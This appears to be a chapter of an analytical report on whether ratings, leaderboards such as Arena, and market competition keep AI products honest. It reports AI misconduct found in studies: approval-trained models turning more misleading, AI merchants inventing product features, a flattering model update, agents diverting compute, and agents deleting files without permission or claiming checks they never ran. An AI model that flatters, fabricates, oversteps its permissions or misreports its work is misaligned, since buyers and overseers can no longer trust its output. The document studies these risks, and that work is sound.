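### Star ratings against laboratory scores

Reviews should help news about quality spread. *Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) tested how well this works by comparing average user ratings on Amazon with scores from Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products. The study covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and sunscreen. The Fiscal Times puts the number of user ratings at 344,157, about 270 per product.

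User ratings were only weakly related to product performance. CU Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016) reports that the product with the higher user rating performed better only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. User ratings didn't predict resale prices either. Ratings were higher for expensive products and premium brands, even after the researchers allowed for Consumer Reports scores. Shoppers still relied heavily on the average rating, and trusted it almost as much when it came from only a few people.

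Despite the 57% figure, reviews may still identify products that break within a week, since avoiding a terrible product is easier than choosing between two good ones. A laboratory may also measure things that a particular buyer doesn't care about.

*Star wars* (de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) summarises and answers three commentaries on the study. Simonson questioned whether objective performance matters, and de Langhe and colleagues maintained that it does. Winer and Fader considered the results neither insightful nor important, and de Langhe and colleagues replied that the pair had misunderstood their aim. They agreed with Kozinets that the study covered only a small part of what consumers experience. *Should We Reach for the Stars?* (Köcher and Köcher, 2018) later replicated the finding that consumers rely on ratings more than they should.

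Simonson's question matters for some goods but less for safety equipment. De Langhe first became interested in the subject while shopping for a child's car seat. TED reports that when Consumer Reports assessed crash protection, a $300 seat scored significantly lower than a $50 one. Parents can judge how a seat looks and how easily it fits the car, but very few will learn how well it protects a child in a crash.

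Average ratings can mislead even when reviewers are honest and have used the product. Meister and Reinholtz, in *User-Generated Star Ratings Are Not Inherently Comparable*, point out that people usually rate one product on its own, while shoppers use the ratings to compare several. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025), in *Research*, report that experienced buyers tend to choose better products and rate them more strictly, so a better product can get a lower score. An AI tool popular with specialists could likewise score lower if they noticed errors that beginners missed.

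### What a laboratory adds

A laboratory can compare products under the same conditions, which few customers can do at home. Consumer Reports says in Nieman Reports' *Critical Condition* that it buys every product it rates and takes no advertising from manufacturers. Another excerpt from the same account, *Consumer Retorts*, responds to a customer who had praised an inexpensive washing machine. In the laboratory, the machine was very noisy, cleaned only fairly well and came last out of 207.

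Laboratories can also discover things that buyers wouldn't know to look for. *Test Bench 1.0 Changelog* (Jakab, 2025) describes how the review site RTINGS measures the cooling capacity, energy efficiency and effect on humidity of portable and window air conditioners. RTINGS found that models with variable-speed compressors suit a wide range of room sizes, so their buyers needn't worry much about choosing the right size. An owner would struggle to learn this from using one unit in one room.

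The hose dispute shows that professional tests can miss a fault. Wirecutter took its measurements too close to the unit, and the official rating gave most of its weight to mild weather. Sellers may also try to influence how officials design a test. Wentworth, who read the public comments on the rating, concluded that manufacturers of single-hose units wanted it to leave out the effect of the incoming air. Laboratory tests therefore help buyers most when the tester is independent and publishes enough detail for others to find its mistakes.

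### When the product can talk

Ratings of air conditioners and car seats are a poor guide to how well they work, even though these products can't flatter their owners. Inaccurate ratings of AI therefore wouldn't by themselves show that AI is swaying its buyers. To support the pessimists' view, AI ratings would have to become less accurate as models improve, or be less accurate than ratings of similar products that can't talk.

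A product that talks can influence how buyers explain its faults. If the owner of a portable air conditioner notices that the hallway is hot, they have to work out why. A talking unit could tell them the afternoon sun is the cause, and an owner who accepts this might never mention the problem in a review.

An AI product can also treat some customers differently from others. Every air conditioner of a given model has the same number of hoses, so a laboratory that tests one learns something about all of them. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could behave well towards most simulated users while misleading a small minority. OpenAI's flattering update showed how quickly a product can change after people have reviewed it. An AI testing laboratory would therefore need to try many kinds of users and repeat its tests after each update.

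But buyers can question an AI model, whereas they can't ask an air conditioner how much warm air it draws into the house. Redwood Research found that AI models typically admitted to leaving work unfinished when asked directly. If developers reward such honesty in training, hidden faults could become easier to find in AI than in ordinary goods, but if they mainly reward high ratings, models could use their answers to explain faults away.

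## Chatbot rankings decided by user votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the nearest thing AI has to mass customer reviews. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Unlike customers who leave star ratings, who have usually tried only one product, Arena voters compare two directly and can't be influenced by the brand. But most voters judge quickly, and they don't have to check whether an answer is right.

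Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, in 2023. Arena (2026) reports more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) says that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the site has since become a business, and by June 2026 was earning $100 million a year by selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other firms. Some of the companies whose chatbots it ranks are therefore also its customers.

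### From votes to scores

Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess. Each AI model has a strength, and the formula predicts how often one will beat another:

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, so it can compare two models even if no voter has compared them directly. On the published scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times its strength. A 100-point lead means 1.78 times the strength, which gives a win rate of 64%. A 50-point lead gives 57%, and a 10-point lead gives just over 51%.

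A score based on user votes measures what voters prefer, whatever their reasons. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI judges to rate answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

### Separating style from content

In August 2024 the site's organisers tried to measure how much of a score came from presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes their method, style control. It adds differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists to the calculation. Length then gets its own score, and a model's score reflects how often it wins after allowing for these features.

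The method measures the difference in length as a proportion of the two answers' combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore count as almost equal, while 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference. Length had the strongest effect, about eight times that of lists, the next strongest. If the published figures are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would beat an equally good one 56% of the time, an advantage worth about 43 points.

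| Model | All prompts | With style control | Hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th | 10th | 14th | 7th |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th | 11th | 4th | 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th | 18th | 5th | 13th |

The two models that fell furthest were small and inexpensive. Before the correction, they had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ordinary prompts. Evidently a model can gain votes through presentation without being among the most capable, which counts a little against the claim that more capable models are better at swaying people.

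Style control can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate that benefit from the appeal of length itself. Style control also misses any feature that nobody has thought to include. After models became more emotionally expressive, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

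### The Llama 4 that people voted for

In early April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version had reached second place on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta had optimised that version for conversation and that it was not the one people could download. AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the rankings.

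LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's contests, including the questions, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena promised to tighten its rules and test the public version.

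Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental". But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away.

The public version did much worse. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The site's maintainers apologised for the incident.

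Meta had entered a different version of its model from the one it released, a labelling problem that a rule can fix. It had also shown that tuning a model for voters could move it past many rivals, which a labelling rule doesn't prevent. If Meta had released the experimental version, its second place would have been legitimate. The two versions may have differed in accuracy as well as manner, so the drop in rank doesn't measure only how much manner swayed voters.

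Voters could not have exposed the mismatch because they never saw the two versions side by side under their names. Once they could vote on the public version, they gave it a low rank. Their votes showed reasonably well which answers people liked, but not that Meta had designed one set of answers to be liked. OpenAI had the same difficulty later that month with its flattering GPT-4o update.

### The best of 27

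A developer can also gain points by testing many versions in private and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies and had entered its own models.

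Even if all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would differ by chance, because a different set of people votes on each one. In 27 random draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. A model with about 4,300 votes has a margin of error of 10 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 5, so the highest-scoring version would average about 10 points above its true value. With only 1,000 votes each, the standard deviation would be about twice as large, and the highest score would be about 20 points above the true value.

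To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can gain from noise alone by choosing the best of several scores. The two sides disagreed mainly about how large the gain is and how long it lasts. LMArena calculated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, which would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions.

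LMArena replied that the simulation's result depended on the spread of scores the researchers chose for the versions. The two estimates are compatible if some versions are truly more popular than others. Suppose the 27 versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 5. The top-scoring version would score about 51 points above the average. About 49 of those points would be real, and the other 2 would be luck that new votes would remove.

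LMArena considers those lasting gains good because the site helps developers find their best models. It is right if the most popular version is also the best. But if the versions differ mainly in length, warmth or confidence, developers end up choosing the one that best sways voters, and collecting more votes only confirms that choice. The Llama 4 case shows that such differences can be large.

Developers can also train their models on the site's questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture with 70% of its examples from the site, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that this test used only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen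 in its live rankings.

A later result from Arena (2026) comes closer to showing this, though for pictures instead of text. In October 2026 the company reported that training on 5 million of its votes, combined with a reward for meeting explicit requirements, lifted an open image model to second place on the live leaderboard. What people like is a large part of a picture's quality, but a smaller part of the quality of advice. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a reward that imitated votes from this site made a model more convincing without making its answers more accurate.

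### The rules in 2026

Arena has since changed some of the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 Arena began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough people had voted after release. Arena had originally planned to do this only for developers who tested more than ten versions at once, so the final rule was stricter.

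Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of 30 April. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. This rule directly addresses what Meta did. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, another of Singh and colleagues' recommendations.

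Arena did not adopt the two recommendations that would do most to prevent developers from selecting among versions. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every private result and to limit each developer to a fixed number of versions, for example three at a time. Developers may still test several versions, subject to Arena's capacity, and may withdraw one before its score settles. Arena shares the results with them privately. The preliminary label addresses lucky scores, but not the selection of a version because voters like its manner.

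### Nine months of progress and no extra votes

On 23 November 2026, the ten highest-rated text models were within 26 points of one another, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site that reports the weekly rankings. The first would be expected to beat the tenth in only 54% of contests. In web development, where voters can see and try the finished page, the top ten covered 81 points, and the first would be expected to beat the tenth 61% of the time.

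| Model | Rank and score for text | Rank and score for web development |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (1,527) | 4th (1,769) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1,513) | 6th (1,765) |
| Muse Wonder | 4th (1,511) | Not in the top ten |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1,506) | 2nd (1,819) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1,503) | 1st (1,824) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in the top ten | 5th (1,766) |

Given these gaps in score, the 10 points a developer could gain by luck from 27 equally good versions would lift a model from seventh place into a tie for third.

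Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's benchmark-based index of ability. In Arena's text rankings, Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the rankings in February. Given their margins of error, the newer model would probably win at most about 51% of contests between them. GPT-6.2 Astra was new to Arena and may not have had enough votes for the text rankings. But its predecessor GPT-6 Astra, which had set a record in mathematics, had been there since September and was not in the top ten either.

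Voters still distinguish between models to some extent. ITHome reported a top text score of 1,505 in July, and Google's Gemini 4 models had raised the leading score by 22 points in four months. But the text rankings are a poor guide to the abilities that benchmarks measure.

One explanation is that most people ask questions that all these models answer well. If so, buyers with similar questions lose little by choosing a cheaper model, and Gemini 4 Carbon costs a quarter as much as Claude Fable 5.2 for the same amount of text. Arena's prompt categories give this explanation some support. Only 5.5% of its prompts count as expert-level, and according to Arena's changelog, these separate models more sharply than the rest do.

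The web development results also fit the reply about checkability, since a visitor can see whether a button works. But an attractive page may win votes despite a security fault that nobody sees. The comparison is also imperfect because Arena ran some models at different effort settings in the two rankings, and different people vote in each.

### Votes and facts

The other explanation is that the answers do differ in quality but voters can't see how. In July 2026, Arena tested this by checking more than 2 million factual claims. AI search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, and the model with the higher average won on accuracy. Arena then combined these results with the votes, giving accuracy a weight of 25% by default.

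Popularity and accuracy had only a weak positive relation. Most of the models that voters scored highest fell in the rankings as the weight on accuracy increased. OpenAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fell sharply.

The trend over time is more worrying for buyers because, as the pessimists' argument predicts, growing popularity with voters was a poor sign of improving accuracy. Models from nearly every developer had become more popular, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed about the same for a year, and the most accurate Gemini models were still the old 2.5 series.

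This doesn't prove that the newer models swayed anyone. They may have won votes by following instructions better or giving more useful answers, and people may have started asking them harder questions. Arena's measure also favours a model that makes a few safe claims over one that makes more claims but gets some wrong. The checker is an AI and can only assess claims it can verify on the web.

In text conversations, answers contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of claims were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would include at least one false claim. Accuracy was lowest in law and government, which would include questions about a café owner's lease.

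In the earlier model of a verdict, voters seem to see only a small share of the differences in accuracy between leading chatbots. Publishing accuracy scores would let them see more, but Arena introduced its combined ranking of popularity and accuracy as an option that visitors have to switch on, so most people who glance at the standard ranking still see only popularity.

### Who did the correcting

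Almost every correction came from specialists. AI researchers objected to Meta's entry. Singh and colleagues began investigating after noticing that the site was showing a Cohere model to voters less often than rival models. Arena's staff found that voters in some contests favoured the answer on the left, so they adjusted the scores. They also began to exclude people whose voting patterns looked arbitrary.

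This supports the market reply in one respect, because a competitor had the motive and skill to expose a practice that benefited larger companies. The response was also fairly quick. LMArena responded to the Llama 4 complaints within days, and the label for preliminary scores followed less than five months after Singh and colleagues published their findings. Ordinary customers could benefit from all this without knowing how it worked.

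But the specialists corrected the ranking without making voters better judges. Someone who votes for a long, confident and mistaken answer usually gets no sign of the mistake. The specialists also had millions of votes to work with, and no café owner or small firm has that much data on the product it uses.

Arena has been moving away from votes for work that people find hard to judge. Its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as whether people download the files and how often they have to correct the model. In September, Arena's staff changed the score for responding to corrections because it gave a model credit for fixing its mistakes but none for avoiding them. Claude Fable 5.2 had a clear lead in the ranking in November.

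In October the company added an index of how often agents take unauthorised actions, make false attributions or claim to have completed work they haven't. It covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and Arena reports that models' conduct has improved from one generation to the next. The best models still sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

Another of Arena's additions could make voters' mistakes easier to exploit. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes a service, launched in July, that ranks models using AI trained to predict people's votes. The service can test a new version of a model without waiting for thousands of people to vote. But if voters overlook false claims, an AI that predicts their votes accurately won't penalize those claims either. A developer could then use the predicted votes to compare hundreds of versions before any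 customer saw one.

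## Competition between AI providers in theory and simulation

A developer that keeps whichever version voters like best could still lose customers to a more accurate rival. The market reply relies on this possibility. In some formal models and simulations, competition protects users almost completely, and in others it barely helps. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what buyers can see and what sellers want.

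### A theorem in favour of competition

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make the strongest formal case for competition. They consider a user who has to make a decision without knowing all the relevant facts, such as a doctor choosing a treatment. Several AI providers know more, but each has its own preferences about what the user decides. The game has four steps:

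1. Each provider fixes how its AI will respond in any conversation, much as a company does when it releases a trained model.
2. The user sees how each AI behaves and works out how best to use it.
3. The user talks to the AI systems and makes a decision.
4. The user and every provider receive a payoff between 0 and 1, which depends on the decision and the facts.

No provider has to want what the user wants. The theorem requires only that some weighted mix of the providers' payoffs comes close to the user's:

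user's payoff ≈ w₁ × provider 1's payoff + w₂ × provider 2's payoff + … + a constant

The weights (w) can't be negative, and they add up to 1. The largest gap between the two sides is called ε.

Suppose a different drug company sponsors each of the doctor's AI systems. Every system favours better treatments, but also its sponsor's drugs. If all the relevant companies take part, averaging the systems' preferences cancels out these biases and leaves the doctor's own goal.

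Under the theorem, at an equilibrium where no provider can do better by changing only its own AI, the user's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned provider would give them. One version lets the user consult every AI but requires that an aligned provider could tell the user which decision is best. Another drops that requirement and has the user evaluate all the providers and then pick one, as a firm might before signing a contract.

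To prove the second version, suppose the user is doing worse than the theorem allows. Any provider could then attract the user by behaving as an aligned provider would. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so each must like the current outcome at least as much as the aligned one. Any weighted mix of their payoffs must then also be at least as high under the current outcome. One such mix, whose weights the user doesn't need to know, is within ε of the user's own payoff, so the current outcome can be at most 2ε worse for the user than the aligned one.

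### Opposed and shared biases

Suppose the café owner asks how much to spend on refitting the new premises, and the right amount is $20,000. One adviser wants the owner to spend $5,000 too much, and another wants $5,000 too little. Each party's loss is the square of the difference, in thousands of dollars, between the amount spent and the amount it prefers.

| Budget | Owner's loss | Adviser who prefers $25,000 | Adviser who prefers $15,000 | Average of these two advisers | Average of two advisers who prefer $25,000 |
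|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 25 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| $20,000 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| $25,000 | 25 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The average loss of the two opposed advisers is always 25 more than the owner's loss. A constant difference doesn't change which budget is best, so ε is zero. If both advisers prefer $25,000, every weighted average of their losses is lowest at $25,000.

Suppose the owner can tell which adviser is closer to the truth and follows that one. If one adviser recommends $25,000, the opposed adviser can win the owner by recommending $16,000. The first can win the owner back with $23,000, and so on until both recommend the true figure of $20,000. Two advisers who both prefer $25,000 have no reason to start this contest.

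The opposed biases can cancel even if they aren't equal. If one adviser wants $10,000 too much and another wants $5,000 too little, their biases cancel when the second gets twice the weight. But biases of $2,000 and $10,000 in the same direction can't cancel, so having a variety of providers isn't enough.

The owner in the example is less shrewd than the user in the theorem, who would know about a constant $5,000 bias and subtract it. A shared bias harms such a user only if it leads providers to withhold information that the user can't reconstruct.

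AI providers have some opposed biases, since they may favour different sponsors, political views or products from their own companies. But they all want high ratings and continued use. Continued use is partly in the buyer's interest, because people tend to keep products that help them. It becomes a problem when a provider can win the same renewal more easily by flattering the buyer, which is the incentive Cheng and colleagues warned about.

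All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann compared favoured the user's leaning, and on average each also agreed with users and flattered them. A mix of these models would therefore still favour the user's leaning.

Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all try to serve the user but make independent, random errors, which average out when there are enough providers. For a problem with ten possible decisions and ten possible states of the world, their formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.1, with 95% probability, when there are 415 providers. A gap of at most 0.2 takes 104. Fewer might be enough in practice, but there are far fewer leading AI developers than either number. If every provider also has the same bias, adding more providers doesn't remove it.

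Buyers also differ in what they want. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users and gives each a separate set of weights. Competition could therefore serve most buyers well but fail those whose interests don't match any mix of providers.

Market prices can also discourage AI misbehaviour, but a shared risk weakens this effect. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents may divert computing power to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing power more valuable, which discourages further diversion. But it raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone and reduces the return to honest production more than the agent's reward for diverting. The model can have two equilibria, one with low diversion and one with high diversion. The estimates Pinter used point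 to a single equilibrium with relatively low diversion for now, but they came from asking leading AI models for plausible values.

### Films, moral judgments and opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of AI judgments come closer to people's preferences than single models do. They asked a model to rate films under 100 differently worded prompts and compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The best weighted mix had a squared error 71% to 75% lower than the best single prompt. In a similar test with 1,000 moral scenarios, mixing reduced the error by about 52%, although the "human" judgments came from an AI model given another prompt. In a third test, mixes of nine language models matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any single model did.

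The simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version. This suggests that the versions shared some errors, since independent errors would tend to cancel out. Some weighted mixes did much better, but the researchers found the weights by using people's actual ratings, so the tests show that good mixes exist but not that a buyer could find one. The theorem doesn't require buyers to find one, because competition is supposed to make that search unnecessary. However, the theorem limits the largest error, or at least the error on outcomes that could arise in equilibrium, while these tests measured the average squared error.

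The researchers also simulated the competition, with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider helped significantly. The simulated games were small, with a handful of possible decisions, and the user knew exactly how good each provider's advice was.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a lot of the user, who knows how each AI behaves, draws the right conclusions from what it says and uses it as well as possible. In the earlier model of a verdict, this user has a check share of 1, so sway has no effect. The theorem therefore shows that competition can overcome providers' bad motives, but it does not cover buyers with poor judgment.

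It also doesn't account for ignorance that all the providers share. All the providers in the model have the same information as the aligned provider the theorem compares them to. If no AI notices the clause about the roof, the café owner could do as well as the theorem guarantees and still have to pay for the roof.

### Why two biased advisers may be no better than none

Consulting two AI systems with opposite biases does not always give a buyer the same protection. In a counterexample from Collina and colleagues, a judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, and the defence lawyer always wants an acquittal. Their payoffs add up to the judge's, so the condition on weighted mixes holds exactly.

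Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge with no information would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent. When the judge hears "innocent", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or not, and the judge acquits.

The judge scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 for getting every case right. Convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer would also score 5/3, so hearing both sides does not improve the judge's average score.

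If the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's strategy into account, the prosecutor gains by exposing the guilty defendants whom the defence calls innocent. The judge gains because each side responds to the other. A firm that compares two AI products can't count on similar protection unless the developers expect such comparisons and each gains by exposing what the other's product hides.

### Models trained to win an audience

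In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) dropped the assumption that users judge well. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for political candidates and social media posts about the news. Simulated customers, voters or readers chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The researchers always instructed the model to stay faithful to the source.

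OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 invented people with short biographies. A second AI, GPT-4o, checked whether the sales pitches were misleading and whether the speeches and posts contained numbers that weren't in the source. The table shows results from the second version of the training.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
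|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Votes, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Votes, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Engagement, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Engagement, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |

The models became more popular in every row, and in five of the six they also wrote more misleading messages or added more unsupported numbers. Most of the increases were small. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose by 14%, from about 23 in 1,024 to about 27. But unsupported numbers became almost three times as common in Qwen's posts after training.

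The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with that 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. For elections, it pairs a gain in votes for Llama with a rise in disinformation for Qwen. The table compares each model only with itself.

El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time. Simulated customers preferred it at nearly the same rate, so the gain in popularity was not limited to an AI audience. Misleading claims can't explain much of the gain, because at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the trained model's pitches in the 49 pairs tested would have been misleading. Training apparently taught the model a more appealing style, with the extra misleading claims as a side effect.

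The side effect also depended on the audience. When the researchers described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misleading sales pitches still rose, by 18% on average. But unsupported numbers in campaign speeches didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The reported margins of error come only from judging the same messages repeatedly, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

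These experiments are often relevant to the pessimists' argument because they show that selecting for approval can increase deception, as in the 2024 experiment on approval without correctness. They do not show that having more rivals makes deception worse. No rival could point out a false claim, and no customer received the product. A monopoly that trained its AI on customers' reactions would have had the same problem.

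### AI merchants with close rivals

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, came closer to testing the effect of rivalry. They built simulated markets from real product catalogues and had AI merchants write their own listings. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' listings. Merchants with distinctive products invented almost nothing, but fabrication rose sharply when many merchants sold the same kind of product. When products are nearly identical, inventing a feature is an easy way to stand out.

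Even when the researchers told the merchants to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features the merchants added under competitive pressure were false. Some of that pressure came from the prompts, such as an instruction to win at all costs, so real merchants with milder instructions might lie less.

AI shoppers also chose listings with invented features over honest ones at least 80% of the time. A shopper that can't check either listing has good reason to prefer the one with more features, unless it expects sellers to lie, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the AI shoppers were gullible.

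Yang and colleagues then added a reputation system based on complaints to the market, because a platform usually can't check every claim. The system ignored the few complaints that satisfied customers make by mistake, and penalised highly rated sellers more heavily because shoppers scrutinise them less. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a system that penalised every complaint equally.

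Lost sales alone barely changed the merchants' behaviour. They became more honest when the system also sent them a note after their rating fell, telling them to reconsider their recent changes. When the note stayed in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Human managers would probably connect lost sales with bad products more readily, but an AI agent that runs a shop by itself may need someone to build in that connection.

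The system also depends on buyers noticing that a seller has misled them. In the basic set-up, 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. If fewer than about 7.5% of misled customers complained, the platform could no longer tell their complaints from the mistaken ones. A café owner can't complain about the roof clause before learning of it, which may take six years or never happen.

### Quacks and lucky stories

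Spiegler (2005), in *The Market for Quacks*, explains how sellers of a worthless treatment can survive competition. Patients are equally likely to recover with or without the treatment, so rational patients wouldn't pay for it. But these patients judge by anecdote:

1. Each patient hears one story about each quack and one about someone who did nothing.
2. Some of the quacks' patients recovered by luck.
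3. A patient who hears that doing nothing failed, and that a quack's patient recovered, pays for treatment.
4. If several quacks have a good story, the patient chooses the cheapest.

Each new quack adds another chance of a lucky story. Suppose 20% of patients recover anyway, and a patient would pay up to $1,000 for a cure. A quack that charges $1,000 makes a sale only if its own story is good and all the others are bad, including the one about doing nothing. With n quacks, the chance of this is 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ. In equilibrium, quacks vary their prices so that every price they use earns the same expected profit, so each quack's average income per patient is $1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ.

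| Number of quacks | Share of patients who pay for treatment | Average spending across all patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | $160 |
| 2 | 29% | $256 |
| 5 | 54% | $328 |
| 10 | 71% | $215 |
| 20 | 79% | $46 |

Adding a few quacks makes patients worse off. With many quacks, price competition reduces the amount patients waste, but even more of them buy a treatment that does nothing. Competition lowers the price, which patients can see, but doesn't improve the quality, which they misjudge.

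Most AI products are useful, unlike the quacks' treatment. *Becoming a bad doctor* (Szech, 2011) extends the model to doctors who differ in their ability to heal. In equilibrium, even the worst doctor makes a profit, because some people hear about one of that doctor's successes and a better doctor's failure. By the same logic, a weak AI adviser could keep some customers indefinitely.

AI buyers can read more than one story about each product. Thousands of reviews would expose quacks if the reviews showed who recovered and included people who had no treatment. Customer reviews of credence goods, such as a lease-review service, lack that information.

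### Who gains by exposing a fault

The models make different assumptions about what buyers see, what sellers want and whether honesty pays.

| Model | What buyers see | What sellers want | When honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing advisers | How well each adviser would serve them | Different decisions by the user | When a seller prefers the honest outcome to the current one |
| Models trained on approval | Two messages | To have their message chosen | Only if the audience happens to prefer the honest message |
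| AI merchants | Listings and ratings | Sales | When complaints lower dishonest sellers' ratings |
| Quacks | One story per seller, and prices | Sales | Never, because every treatment is worthless |

If buyers could judge advice as well as the user in the theorem does, sellers competing for their business would have to offer better advice to get it. The same desire for sales works against buyers when sellers can win them with a longer list of claims or an anecdote about a lucky result. Competition should therefore protect AI buyers best in work they can check, and least in credence goods such as the lease review.

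A rival could show buyers flaws they can't see for themselves, but this may not be profitable. Suppose an AI company spends $1 million to prove that a competitor's lease reviews miss important clauses, and 50,000 customers, each worth $50 in profit, leave the competitor. If the company is the only alternative, it earns $2.5 million from them. If the customers spread evenly among four companies, it earns $625,000, which is less than it spent. And if its own reviews miss the same clauses, it may lose some of its own customers.

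Even good sellers may not want buyers to be better informed. McGuire (1983) modelled a market in which patients learn about doctors only through treatment and come to trust those who have served them well. Too many incompetent doctors stay in practice in this market, yet even the most competent may oppose giving patients information about quality. A likely reason is that a patient's trust makes it harder for other doctors to compete, which benefits good doctors as well as bad ones. An AI company with loyal subscribers could have the same reason to oppose independent tests.

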